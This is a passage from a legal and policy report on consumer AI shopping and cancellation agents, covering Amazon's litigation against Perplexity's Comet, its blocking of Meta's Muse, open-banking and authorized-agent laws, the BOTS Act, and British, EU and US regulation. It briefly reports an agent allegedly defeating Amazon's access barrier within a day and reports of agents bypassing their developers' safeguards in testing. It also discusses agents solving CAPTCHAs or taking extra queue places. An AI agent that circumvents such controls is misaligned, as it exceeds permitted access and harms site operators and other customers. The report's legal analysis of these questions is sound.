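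Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of federal and state law, according to *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (Konnath, 2026). Amazon's argument has some force even for people who like consumer agents, because Amazon had refused permission repeatedly and in writing, and Perplexity had declined to label its assistant. A shop owner would normally expect the law to support such a clear refusal.

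On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed the request. It argued that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the assistant and created "profound uncertainty" about when a maker is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). That criticism is partly fair, because the judges said that more control by the maker might change the result but didn't say how much control would be enough.

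On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

### Amazon changes its argument

The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers' activity contradicted. If Amazon proved that those servers had contacted its store directly, it would disprove the main fact behind the August ruling. The trial court appears not to have decided either point yet.

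Amazon had blocked another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. It told customers who sent Muse to shop on Amazon that an unauthorized AI agent was breaking the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, collects account data and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent never sees the passwords it uses.

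Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for shopping, where an app that brings in orders also puts itself between the restaurant and its diners, but not for cancelling, because a restaurant, unlike a subscription service, can't keep charging customers who have stopped using it.

Muse is harder to defend than Comet because it uses a browser in Meta's cloud. Its page requests presumably come from Meta's computers, so Meta can't easily argue that only its users contact Amazon. If Amazon sued under the CFAA, it could cite Power Ventures, a precedent Meta won when it was called Facebook. Meta would have to explain why a customer's permission should be enough for Muse when it wasn't enough for Power.

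### Contract, trespass and broken locks

The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. A site's terms can give it a strong legal claim. After hiQ won against LinkedIn on the CFAA, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

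But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions, but an agent's maker may not have. Amazon might still be able to hold Perplexity to them, because if Perplexity did manage Amazon accounts for "Buy with Pro", it presumably accepted the conditions when it opened them.

A company can also sue an outsider who knowingly leads its customers to break their contracts, a claim called tortious interference. Amazon's letters would help it prove that Perplexity knew about the terms. Proving harm would be harder, especially against an agent that only cancels. A streaming service would have to explain what it lost when customers who were entitled to cancel used software to do it. It could seek an injunction instead, but it would then need the kind of evidence the Ninth Circuit found lacking in Amazon's case.

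Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, an action for interfering with someone's belongings, which courts have applied to computers. California's highest court limited it in Intel v. Hamidi (2003), where a former employee had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Cancelling a subscription takes only a few page requests, so an agent acting for one customer would fall far short of that threshold, but a popular agent that made 20 times as many requests as a person might reach it.

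The Digital Millennium Copyright Act could be more dangerous to agents. It forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a shop's photographs and descriptions may be copyrighted. In 2007 a federal judge in California treated Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA as such a measure when ruling for the company against RMG, which supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy seats in bulk.

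An agent that solves such a test on the way to a product page therefore takes a real risk. Amazon's claim that Perplexity got past its August 2025 barrier within a day could matter here. It is less clear what copyrighted work a barrier in front of a cancel button protects, although a company could put the same barrier in front of everything on its site. An agent that stops and asks its user to complete the test avoids this risk.

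Companies with a weak claim can still use it as a threat. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods". In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that the ruling invites courts to examine exactly what each agent's maker does, which he expects to produce inconsistent results and high legal costs. Perplexity could pay for a 96-page brief, but a nonprofit offering a free cancellation agent might give up at the first legal threat.

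### Could a company sue its own customer?

Goldman raises the possibility that, if the user does the accessing, a company could sue the user, including under the CFAA. A CFAA claim would have to get past both Van Buren and Power Ventures. The customer has a valid password for the account, and in Power Ventures the judges said that violating the terms of use isn't enough. A company might reply that it had warned the customer directly, as Amazon did in its message to Muse users. But that message objected to the agent, and the customer was still welcome to log in and shop by hand. A court in the Ninth Circuit would probably be reluctant to accept the company's argument, given the circuit's concern about turning users into criminals.

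A contract claim against a customer would be easier to make, because the customer agreed to the terms and broke them, but it would hardly be worth the trouble. If the agent cancelled a $12 subscription that the customer could have cancelled by hand, the damages would be close to nothing. A company that wants to punish the customer can close the account instead.

The risk is greater for a customer whose agent does damage, for example by placing and returning hundreds of orders. Even then, the company would have to sue over the damage, and the use of an agent would be a minor part of the case.

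Goldman sees a difficult choice for the law. If every contractual ban were enforceable, people would have to check whether they had permission each time they visited a website with new software. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and site owners need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman worries that they will claim more power than they need.

### Five ways to cancel a streaming subscription

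The table applies these rules to a customer who wants to cancel a streaming service that forbids agents and has told the agent's maker to stay away. It assumes that a court in one of the western states hears the case.

| How the agent works | What contacts the service's website | Can the service use the CFAA against the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| A browser on the customer's computer, guided by the maker's servers (Comet) | The customer's computer | Probably not, after the August ruling |
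| A browser and an AI model that both run on the customer's computer | The customer's computer | Almost certainly not |
| A browser on the maker's servers (Muse) | The maker's servers | Possibly, and Power Ventures would help the service |
| The maker's staff log in with the customer's password | The staff's computers | Probably, because people working for the maker enter the account |
| An agent phones or writes to customer services | Nothing | No, because nobody logs in |

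The Comet and Muse designs would open the same pages and press the same button, so a customer would notice little difference between them. The service would also gain little by favouring one over the other. But the maker is much safer legally if the browser runs on the customer's own machine.

Despite that advantage, an agent in the customer's browser can't work while the computer is switched off. An agent in the cloud can, so it can wait three weeks for a free trial to end.

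An agent that acts on its own initiative could also be in a weaker legal position. The August ruling described an assistant working at the user's direction, and the judges left open a different result for an agent with more autonomy. An agent that asks its user before each cancellation, as Rocket Money's Rowan does, is legally safer than one with a standing instruction to cancel anything unused.

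The maker of a cloud agent has an argument from copyright law. Goldman recalls a case about Cablevision, which let its customers record television programmes on machines that the company ran. The court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By the same logic, a customer who tells Muse to cancel a subscription is the one who accesses the account, even though Meta's computers do the work. No court has to extend a copyright rule to a hacking law, but the reasoning fits what the customer is doing and would spare courts from deciding cases based on where a browser runs.

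Courts elsewhere in the United States may disagree with the Ninth Circuit, and Congress could change the law. For now, a careful maker would build its agent like Comet and keep a record of what each user asked it to do.

### Contractual bans in the European Union

European companies can also use contracts against automated visitors, as the airline Ryanair showed in a case against PR Aviation. This Dutch company ran a website where people could compare budget flights and book them for a commission, and it took some of its data automatically from Ryanair's site. Ryanair required visitors to its site to tick a box accepting terms that banned extracting data automatically for commercial purposes without a written licence.

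EU law protects some databases through copyright, or through a special right for those who invested substantially in building them. It gives lawful users of these databases certain freedoms that a contract can't remove, such as extracting small parts of the contents. PR Aviation wanted the same freedoms for Ryanair's flight data. In January 2015 the EU's highest court ruled that they don't apply to a database that neither right protects. EU database law therefore left Ryanair free to restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law.

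Oddly, a company with no special rights in its data can impose stricter terms than one that has them, because the law's protections for users apply only where the owner has those rights. A price-comparison agent in Europe may therefore face a valid contractual ban even when it reads only ordinary prices on public pages, if someone has accepted the terms. In the United States, Meta v. Bright Data suggests that a site's terms may not apply to an agent that stays logged out, but the court was interpreting the particular wording of Meta's terms.

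A person who sends an agent to find a flight has some defences that PR Aviation, as a business, lacked. Planning a personal holiday is hardly a commercial purpose, so a ban worded like Ryanair's might not apply, although a company could easily write a broader one. Under EU consumer law, an unfair term in a standard contract doesn't bind a consumer. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the two sides at the consumer's expense.

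A ban on all software could be hard to justify under that test when the customer only wants to end the contract. The company would have a better case for banning agents that place orders, because it could cite fraud and the cost of returns. Even if the customer won, the ruling would only remove the ban from the contract, without obliging the company to let the agent through its anti-bot measures.

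## Have governments ever made companies deal with a customer's agent?

Governments have required companies to deal with someone acting for the customer in a few fields. Banks in Europe must let licensed third parties read accounts and start payments, and businesses in California must accept privacy requests from anyone a customer appoints. Lawmakers mostly wrote these rules before AI agents existed. How well the rules work has depended on what companies may still refuse and whether anyone checks that they comply.

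### Open banking in Europe and Britain

Early budgeting apps and payment services often asked customers for their bank passwords and used them to read the bank's web pages, much as a browser agent does now. Banks objected on security grounds. German banks' standard terms forbade customers to enter their PINs on other companies' websites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found those terms illegal because they shut out rival payment services.

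An EU directive that took effect in January 2018 requires banks to let a third party read a customer's payment account, or start a payment from it, if the customer has explicitly agreed. The third party must be licensed or registered with a financial regulator, carry insurance and identify itself to the bank, normally with a digital certificate. The bank can't insist on a contract with the third party before giving access, so it can't make access depend on a fee or on terms like Amazon's.

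A bank may refuse a customer's agent only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must also tell the customer and report the refusal to its regulator. A shop that blocks a browser agent doesn't have to tell the agent's user.

The refund for unauthorised payments also covers payments made through a third party. The bank pays the customer first, then claims the money from the third party if that company was at fault.

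Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU and had already gone further. Its competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to fund a body that wrote common technical standards and published figures on how reliably each bank's connection worked. By mid-2025 about 15 million people and businesses in Britain were using open banking. Elsewhere in Europe the connections varied more, and some banks made them tiresome to use, which shows that companies required to admit agents can still obstruct them. In 2020 the European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, had to spell out which hurdles were unlawful, including making customers prove their identity more often than necessary. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a replacement law meant to remove the remaining barriers.

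Open banking only partly covers the tasks consumers most want help with. An agent working through a licensed provider can use it to find a forgotten subscription in the customer's account, but not to cancel the subscription or dispute a charge. The customer has to renew the permission at regular intervals, every 90 days in Britain, and may forget to. A hobbyist who writes an agent to run at home can't connect it to the bank without going through a licensed company.

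Payments normally need the customer's approval each time, so an agent usually can't make them unattended. Britain's banks let customers authorise a series of future transfers between their own accounts with a single approval, setting a maximum for each payment and each month. The same kind of limit would suit an agent with a household budget.

### The American fight over section 1033

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, entitles consumers to their own account data on request. The CFPB took until October 2024 to write a rule applying it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the rule covered banks with at least $850 million in assets and some other financial companies. They would have to give customers, and third parties that customers had authorised, two years of transactions and the terms of the account in electronic form.

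The rule also banned fees for the data and put limits on third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). An app could use the data only for the product the customer had asked for, and permission to collect it would last one year. These limits would have ruled out the kind of business Unrollme ran with its users' receipts, at least for bank data.

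Banks sued at once. Much of the dispute is about the word "representative" in Dodd-Frank, which defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". The banks say the words beside "representative" limit it to people with a formal duty to the consumer, such as a guardian, and that it doesn't cover a technology company with a consent screen. Financial apps and their supporters answer that Congress must have meant "representative" to cover something that "agent" and "trustee" do not.

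Both are ordinary ways to read a statute, and the choice matters a great deal for consumer agents. On the banks' reading, Rocket Money might have no right to its members' data even with their clear permission. A company that owed its users a legal duty of loyalty, as Owens and Law propose, would have a much better claim, because acting loyally for somebody else makes a person an agent in law. Whether a company gets access may therefore depend on whether it owes its users loyalty.

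In 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB first told the court that its own rule was unlawful and then decided to rewrite it. In its notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (August 2025), it asked for comments on who can be a consumer's representative, fees to cover a bank's costs, security and privacy. The agency wanted to finish the new rule by the end of that year, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*, but it missed that date. On 29 October 2025 the court suspended the old rule's compliance dates. The first deadline, 1 April 2026 for the largest banks, passed with the rule existing "on paper, but not in practice", according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

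Late in 2025 the CFPB said it expected to run out of money and told the court it would issue an interim final rule, which would have taken effect without the usual public comments first (Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*). In summer 2026 it instead sent the White House an ordinary proposal for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The agency appears not to have published the text yet. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reports that experts expect either the banks or the financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the rule handles fees.

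The CFPB was considering letting banks charge for data requests beyond a free allowance, according to a Ballard Spahr analysis described in PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. At five cents a request, a figure chosen only for illustration, an agent's daily checks of an account would cost $18.25 a year. Monthly checks would cost 60 cents, or nothing if the free allowance covered them. Monthly checks are enough to catch a forgotten subscription, but they are too infrequent for an agent that watches for fraud or warns its user before an overdraft.

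Banks have a reasonable point about costs, because they pay for the systems that answer requests that apps can send at any hour. But banks also compete with the apps, so they have a reason to set fees above their costs. Some banks haven't waited for the rule. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, announced in 2025 that it would charge for access and signed paid agreements with the main companies that carry data between banks and apps.

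American open banking therefore runs on private contracts, which a bank can renegotiate. AI agents may have a harder time getting access to customers' accounts. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that major banks are moving to keep them out and that lawyers expect litigation.

### Australia's power to order companies to act

Australia has the law closest to what a cancellation agent would need. Its Consumer Data Right made banks and energy companies share a customer's data with companies accredited by the competition regulator. In August 2024 parliament amended the law to extend the scheme from reading data to taking action. An accredited company could tell a bank to make a payment, or tell a provider to change a customer's details, open an account or close one.

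Under the amendment, a company may not refuse a valid instruction of this kind if it would normally do the same thing when the customer asked directly. It can still refuse a transfer that looks fraudulent or an account closure that the contract doesn't allow, but it can't refuse just because the request came through an intermediary.

No customer appears to have used it yet. The amendment applies only to types of action that the responsible minister has declared, and the government doesn't seem to have declared any. It chose instead to simplify the data-sharing scheme. A review for the Australian Banking Association, the banks' trade body, found that only 0.31% of bank customers had an active data-sharing arrangement at the end of 2023, after the industry had spent about A$1.5 billion. The banks had an interest in describing the scheme as a waste, and use may have been low partly because giving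 consent was awkward. Even so, after so much spending for so few users, a government might hesitate to order a second round of building. Britain concentrated first on making the connections work, and its scheme has far more users.

### California's authorized agents

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies well beyond banks. It lets residents tell larger businesses to disclose, correct or delete their personal information, or to stop selling it. Residents can appoint an "authorized agent", a person or a company, to make these requests for them, and the agent doesn't need a licence.

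A business may ask more of the agent when a false request could do more harm. It can always demand the customer's signed permission. If the agent asks to see or delete a file, the business can also make the customer confirm the permission directly or prove their identity, because a mistake could hand the file to a stranger. It can't demand this extra step when the agent only asks it to stop selling the customer's data. Cancelling a streaming subscription carries about the same low risk, so a similar rule for cancellation would probably require only signed permission.

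In March 2025 California's privacy regulator fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly because Honda made customers confirm directly that they had authorised an agent, even for requests where state rules didn't allow this check. Honda had also asked people for more information than it needed.

A browser can make one of these requests without the visitor filling in a form, creating an account or solving a puzzle. The Global Privacy Control is a signal that a browser sends when it loads a page, and covered businesses in California must treat it as a valid instruction not to sell or share the visitor's data. From January 2027, every company that makes a browser must offer Californians a setting that sends this kind of signal. The signal is about as simple as a consumer agent can be, and it is the only one discussed here that works on ordinary websites without the company's consent.

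Many companies have ignored the signal. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million in a settlement with California's attorney general that covered its failure to process it. When Consumer Reports tested 40 online retailers in 2025, 12 seemed to disregard it. The tests judged compliance by the adverts shoppers later saw, which is indirect evidence because a company can obey the signal and still show an advert for another reason. But visitors usually have no way to check whether a company has complied, which makes the signal easy to ignore.

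Data brokers have been worse. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, asked all 543 brokers then registered in California what information they held, and more than 40% never answered. In their audit, Sun and colleagues ran into the same companies' CAPTCHAs and half-hidden forms. Writing to all 475 brokers on their initial list would take a person about 79 hours, at ten minutes each.

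A 2023 law replaced all that with a single request. Since January 2026 Californians have been able to ask every registered broker to delete their data through one state website, after proving that they live in the state. An authorized agent may help them. Since 1 August 2026 brokers have had to collect the requests at least every 45 days and act on them. A broker that can't match a request to a person with enough certainty to delete the data can no longer ignore the request and must stop selling the data.

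A broker that fails to delete owes $200 for each request for each day. One that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days would owe $6 million, whereas obstruction usually saves companies money. The brokers' duty is a few months old, so there is little evidence yet on whether they comply. It also doesn't cover information a company collected from its own customers, so it doesn't stop a streaming service from keeping a subscriber's data or making it hard to cancel, even if every broker deletes its records.

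### Ryanair and the travel agencies

In the Italian case, Ryanair began under no duty of this kind. It prefers to sell its flights on its own site, and EU database law had not helped PR Aviation against it. Competition law is instead concerned with whether a company is using great market power to shut others out.

In December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority announced that it had fined Ryanair and its parent company €255,761,692 for abusing a dominant position between April 2023 and at least April 2025 (*Ryanair DAC and its parent company Ryanair Holdings plc fined*, 2025). Ryanair carried 38–40% of passengers on routes to and from Italy, and the authority thought this and other advantages let it act largely without regard to competitors and customers. The complaint came from online and high-street travel agencies, which buy Ryanair seats for their customers and often combine them with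 another airline's flight or a hotel.

According to the authority, Ryanair's obstruction grew in stages. From April 2023, Ryanair made people who had bought through an agency go through facial recognition on its site. At the end of that year, after the investigation had begun, it blocked agencies' bookings completely or intermittently, refused their payment methods and deleted accounts in bulk. Early in 2024, it offered partnership agreements that limited agencies' ability to sell its flights together with other services, while it blocked some bookings and called agencies that wouldn't sign "pirate OTAs" (online travel agencies).

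Facial recognition is the tactic most relevant to consumer agents because it put the burden on the passenger. Travellers who had saved time by using an agency lost some of it to an identity check. Ryanair has long said that such checks protect passengers from agencies that overcharge them or give the airline false contact details, which can prevent it from sending refunds or delay warnings. That concern is real, and it resembles retailers' fear of being blamed for an agent's mistakes. The authority still found that the measures, taken together, were abusive.

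In April 2025 Ryanair offered agencies a version of its booking page that they could place inside their websites, with a connection for their computer systems. The authority accepted that this could restore competition if Ryanair implemented it properly. It did not require Ryanair to accept whatever software an agency chose.

Ryanair has appealed to the Lazio regional administrative court and expects the courts to take up to three years. Ryanair's *20F Statement 2026* (2026), its annual filing for American investors, relies on two rulings from January 2024 in which a Milan appeal court found that the airline's direct sales model benefited consumers and wasn't an abuse. It also notes that in May 2026 Italy's highest administrative court threw out a smaller fine on Ryanair in an unrelated case because the authority had treated it less favourably than other airlines. Ryanair has recorded a charge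 of €85 million, about a third of the fine, which suggests it hopes to pay less than the full fine. The fine equals roughly 4% of its Italian revenue over the two years in question.

The decision helps a consumer agent only against a company that dominates its market. A newspaper with 3% of readers could block every agency and agent without breaking this law. Regulators also need time to prove dominance, and here they acted after two years, by which time the tactics had largely succeeded.

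### Concert tickets and the BOTS Act

American law protects the barriers that ticket sellers put up. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids anyone to "circumvent a security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or the order in which people buy. The FTC brought its first cases in 2021, alleging that three New York brokers had used software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. The judgment was for more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

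The FTC brought the next case in August 2025, against Key Investment Group, a Maryland reseller. It alleged that the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a six-ticket limit. That averages fewer than six per account, so each purchase on its own would have looked like a fan's. The National Consumers League, an advocacy group, welcomed the suit but noted that it was only the second enforcement action in nearly a decade.

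Key Investment Group had already sued the FTC. Its *Complaint* (2025) argues that the Act is unconstitutionally vague if it covers resellers who don't use bots. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland let the FTC's case go ahead because the Act isn't only about bots, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. The reseller's constitutional challenge is also still pending, and in May the FTC asked the judge to reconsider his refusal to end it.

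In July 2026 a Georgia broker, Elite Events, agreed to settle similar allegations. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026), it allegedly used hundreds of accounts in invented names or employees' names, and thousands of virtual card numbers, to get past the limits. The company and its officers neither admitted nor denied this. They nominally owe $10.8 million but will pay $300,000, less than 3%, unless they are found to have lied about their finances. A broker weighing these cases might well decide the risk is worth taking.

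The Act applies regardless of whom the buyer represents, so a genuine fan's agent can violate it too. An agent that waits its turn in the online queue and buys two tickets does not violate the Act, though it may break the seller's terms. If it takes 30 places in the queue to improve its chances, or solves a puzzle meant to keep software out, it could break the law even though the fan only wants two seats.

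### Where lawmakers have drawn the line

Lawmakers don't object to automation as such. California requires businesses to obey an automated signal, while a judge has let the BOTS Act be applied to a reseller who denies using bots. Customers' permission doesn't explain the difference either, because even if thirty fans each authorised the same agent, it would still be illegal for that agent to defeat the ticket queue.

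A better way to separate the cases is by whether the automation takes something from other customers. Concert seats are scarce, so a broker who gets 273 of them leaves fewer for everyone else. A customer who reads a bank statement, has data deleted or cancels a subscription takes nothing from other customers. Congress let lenders disregard disputes from credit repair firms even though each one could be legitimate, but in that case the volume of letters used up staff time that other borrowers needed.

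Every law that requires companies to deal with a customer's agent also leaves somebody answerable for that agent. European banks deal with licensed firms, Australia's scheme has accredited ones, and a Californian business can ask for a signature. Elite Events, by contrast, allegedly used invented names to hide its identity. None of the laws protects an agent that disguises itself to get past a barrier. A maker that wanted companies to be required to deal with its agent would have to accept being identified.

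The table sets out which tasks these precedents cover.

| What the customer asks the agent to do | Nearest precedent | Must the company cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a subscription in European or British bank records | Open banking | Yes, with a licensed provider |
| Find one in American bank records | Section 1033 | Not at present; private contracts decide |
| Close an account in Australia | The 2024 amendment | Only after the minister declares that action |
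| Stop a business selling personal data in California | Authorized agents, browser signal | Yes |
| Buy a flight to Italy through an agency | Ryanair decision | Only if the airline is dominant, and an appeal is pending |
| Buy concert tickets in the United States | BOTS Act | No, and getting round the seller's controls is illegal |
| Cancel a streaming subscription | None of these | No |

Phone companies come closest to filling the last row. When an American customer moves a number to a new carrier, the new carrier asks the old one to release it, and the old one can't refuse even if the customer owes money. The customer never has to talk to the department that would try to change their mind. Criminals used the same process to steal numbers, so in 2023 the Federal Communications Commission required stronger identity checks, but it kept the right to move. The arrangement depends on a new company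 that wants the customer, and someone who only wants to cancel a streaming service has no such company to make the request.

Companies could fairly object that banks were easier to regulate, because they are few, already supervised, and had computer systems that a common standard could connect. Any small business can sell a subscription, and requiring a local newspaper to build and maintain a bank-grade connection would be disproportionate. California's approach is cheaper, since a small firm can answer a signed request by email. An equivalent rule for cancellation would require companies to act on a signed instruction that the customer's agent sends to a published address, unless they had a specific reason to suspect fraud.

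## Are governments now moving to protect or restrict consumer agents?

When Amazon blocks Meta's Muse, a government can respond in several ways. It can tolerate consumer agents and leave their makers and the companies they visit to fight over access with contracts, software and lawsuits. It can regulate the makers, holding them responsible if they mislead users or misuse their data. Or it can require companies to give agents access, as European law already requires banks to do for licensed payment apps.

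Governments can combine these approaches. Companies have less reason to refuse an agent if a regulator supervises its maker, so policing can make a right of access easier to introduce. On its own, though, policing protects people from the agent's maker but not from a company that won't let them cancel.

### Britain polices the makers

In March 2026 Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, published *Agentic AI and consumers*. It describes comparing tariffs, managing subscriptions and pursuing complaints as tiring work that is hardest on people with little time or confidence. An agent that did this work in the background could save them time and perhaps get them better prices.

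The CMA illustrates this with an imaginary service that flags unused subscriptions, looks for cheaper insurance and broadband, and switches or cancels once the customer approves. It suggests that the agent should ask before any high-risk action and disclose its incentives, and that it should be clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. Rules like these could help the man with the $400 loaf, but the CMA offers them only as illustrations.

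The CMA also worries that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that suit its maker, that users may stop checking its work, and that sellers' pricing agents may learn not to undercut each other. But it does not discuss companies that refuse to deal with agents, and its hypothetical service cancels subscriptions as though every seller would cooperate.

The CMA comes closest to addressing sellers that refuse agents when it warns about agents that work only within one company's products. It wants open technical standards, secure digital identity and easier transfer of personal data, so that people can change agents and an agent can work with many companies. These measures would help sellers that are willing to admit agents but put no pressure on those that aren't. The CMA also thinks "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" would be wrong for Britain.

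The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published the same day, has more force because it explains existing law. A business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the software, and the CMA can fine it for the agent's breaches. A streaming service whose chatbot misleads customers about their right to cancel could therefore be breaking the law. The guidance also applies to the makers of consumer agents. A service that uses an agent to find deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Many of the models that recommended sponsored flights in the experiment by Wu and colleagues would not have met that standard.

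British regulators became more active as Muse approached. On 8 October the data protection regulator, the ICO, opened a six-week call for evidence on agents that will inform guidance and a statutory code. It had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about reports that agents had bypassed their safeguards during testing. These were only enquiries, and the ICO had found nobody in breach (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*).

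The CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), covers how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will cooperate as more people use them. It announced no new rights or duties. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers, including the Chancellor, about their work and what they expect of companies launching agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

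Muse reached Britain on 24 November. The CMA (2026) responded the same day, saying that agents could bring people significant benefits, that similar products would probably follow within months, and that their makers must give clear information and fair terms. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of companies offering agents in financial services, including technology companies and social media platforms. According to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026), the FCA wants agents to have clear limits and has given examples of good and poor practice.

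Britain is policing agents, so a British Muse user can complain to a regulator about a misleading recommendation. But the user has no obvious remedy if a shop's anti-bot measures block the agent. Loosemore sees a similar gap in public services, where no senior figure in government has said how officials will treat agents acting for citizens. Loosemore fears that waiting will let the big technology companies set the terms.

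The CMA could do more with powers it already has. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can impose conduct requirements on companies it designates as having a particularly strong and lasting position in a digital market. It designated Google and Apple in 2025, so it could in principle make them open their services to rival agents. The power doesn't cover ordinary subscription businesses. Once the Act's subscription rules take effect, a customer might argue that a puzzle designed to stop software is an unnecessary cancellation step, though the company would answer that a person can solve it in seconds.

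### The European Union opens some data

The EU has more rules that affect agents, though it wrote most of them with other technology in mind. The Digital Markets Act applies to the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. A gatekeeper must give users, or anyone they authorise, free and continuous access to the data that their use of the service generates.

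An agent with its user's permission could therefore read their purchase history on Amazon's marketplace without scraping pages. That would help it spot repeat purchases or find the receipt for a faulty kettle. But the right covers only data, so Amazon doesn't have to let the agent order a new kettle or return the old one. Gatekeepers must also let people stop using their main services without undue difficulty, but that duty doesn't explicitly allow software to do this for them.

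In January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act, opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android features as its own assistant, Gemini. This could allow independent agents to work properly on Android phones, but they would still have to get into each shop's website on their own.

Consumer law covers far more companies. An EU directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits aggressive selling, and counts "onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers" to ending a contract as a sign of it. A company that made every customer go through 23 screens to cancel would risk breaking the directive. Blocking only agents would be safer, because courts usually ask how a practice affects the average consumer, who can still cancel by hand. The directive also applies to companies that make agents, so they can breach it by misleading their users.

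The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems and the companies that supply and use them. It has no rules on when a website must accept AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act is poorly suited even to regulating agents and the companies that supply and use them, because the EU wrote it before agents came into wide use.

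The Digital Fairness Act could change more. The Commission has been preparing it to deal with dark patterns, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and other problems found in its review of consumer law, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. There is no sign so far that it will give people a right to use an agent, but easier cancellation would still help agents, since they use the same pages as their users.

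The EU's approach is therefore also closest to policing, although it requires the largest platforms to share data. People in the EU have no more right than people in Britain to use an agent on a newspaper's website to cancel a subscription.

### The United States leaves it to the courts

The US government has taken no general position on whether companies must let customers use AI agents, and in practice it tolerates both the agents and the companies that block them. The August ruling for Perplexity lets one kind of browser agent work on Amazon for now, but no federal rule stopped Amazon from blocking Muse seven weeks later.

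The Trump administration is unlikely to want many new rules. In November 2026 Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). The administration has also tried to limit AI regulation by the states. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes a draft of nearly 300 pages that Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote in response to Trump's call for one federal law in place of state rules. The bill would regulate AI developers by imposing a "duty of care" on them.

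A ban on state rules could matter a lot here, because Pattison and colleagues think states may be able to act on agents sooner than Congress. As of July 2026, though, they knew of no state legislature that had taken up the subject. They found little more activity in Washington, where agents had appeared in a defence law and a report on government spending.

The FTC appears not to have said whether companies may turn away a customer's agent. According to Nair (2026), in *Warner Drops the AI AGENT Act*, the FTC considers existing law sufficient. Pattison and colleagues concluded that the FTC could use that law to address secrecy but not to create a general right of access. They cite two recent defeats, including the Eighth Circuit's decision against the click-to-cancel rule, to show how easily a rule creating such a right could fall.

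Their best idea for the FTC is that a service may be deceiving subscribers if it promises them full access but slows down or refuses their agents without telling them. The FTC would have to show that the omission was likely to affect customers' decisions. That would be difficult today, since few people choose a streaming service by how well it works with agents, though it should get easier as agents spread. The company could also end the deception by announcing the ban, as eBay has done, while still blocking agents.

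The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Blocking an agent that is trying to stop an unwanted charge might qualify as unfair. Pattison and colleagues accept that the argument fails if the company has a real concern about security, fraud, privacy or its servers.

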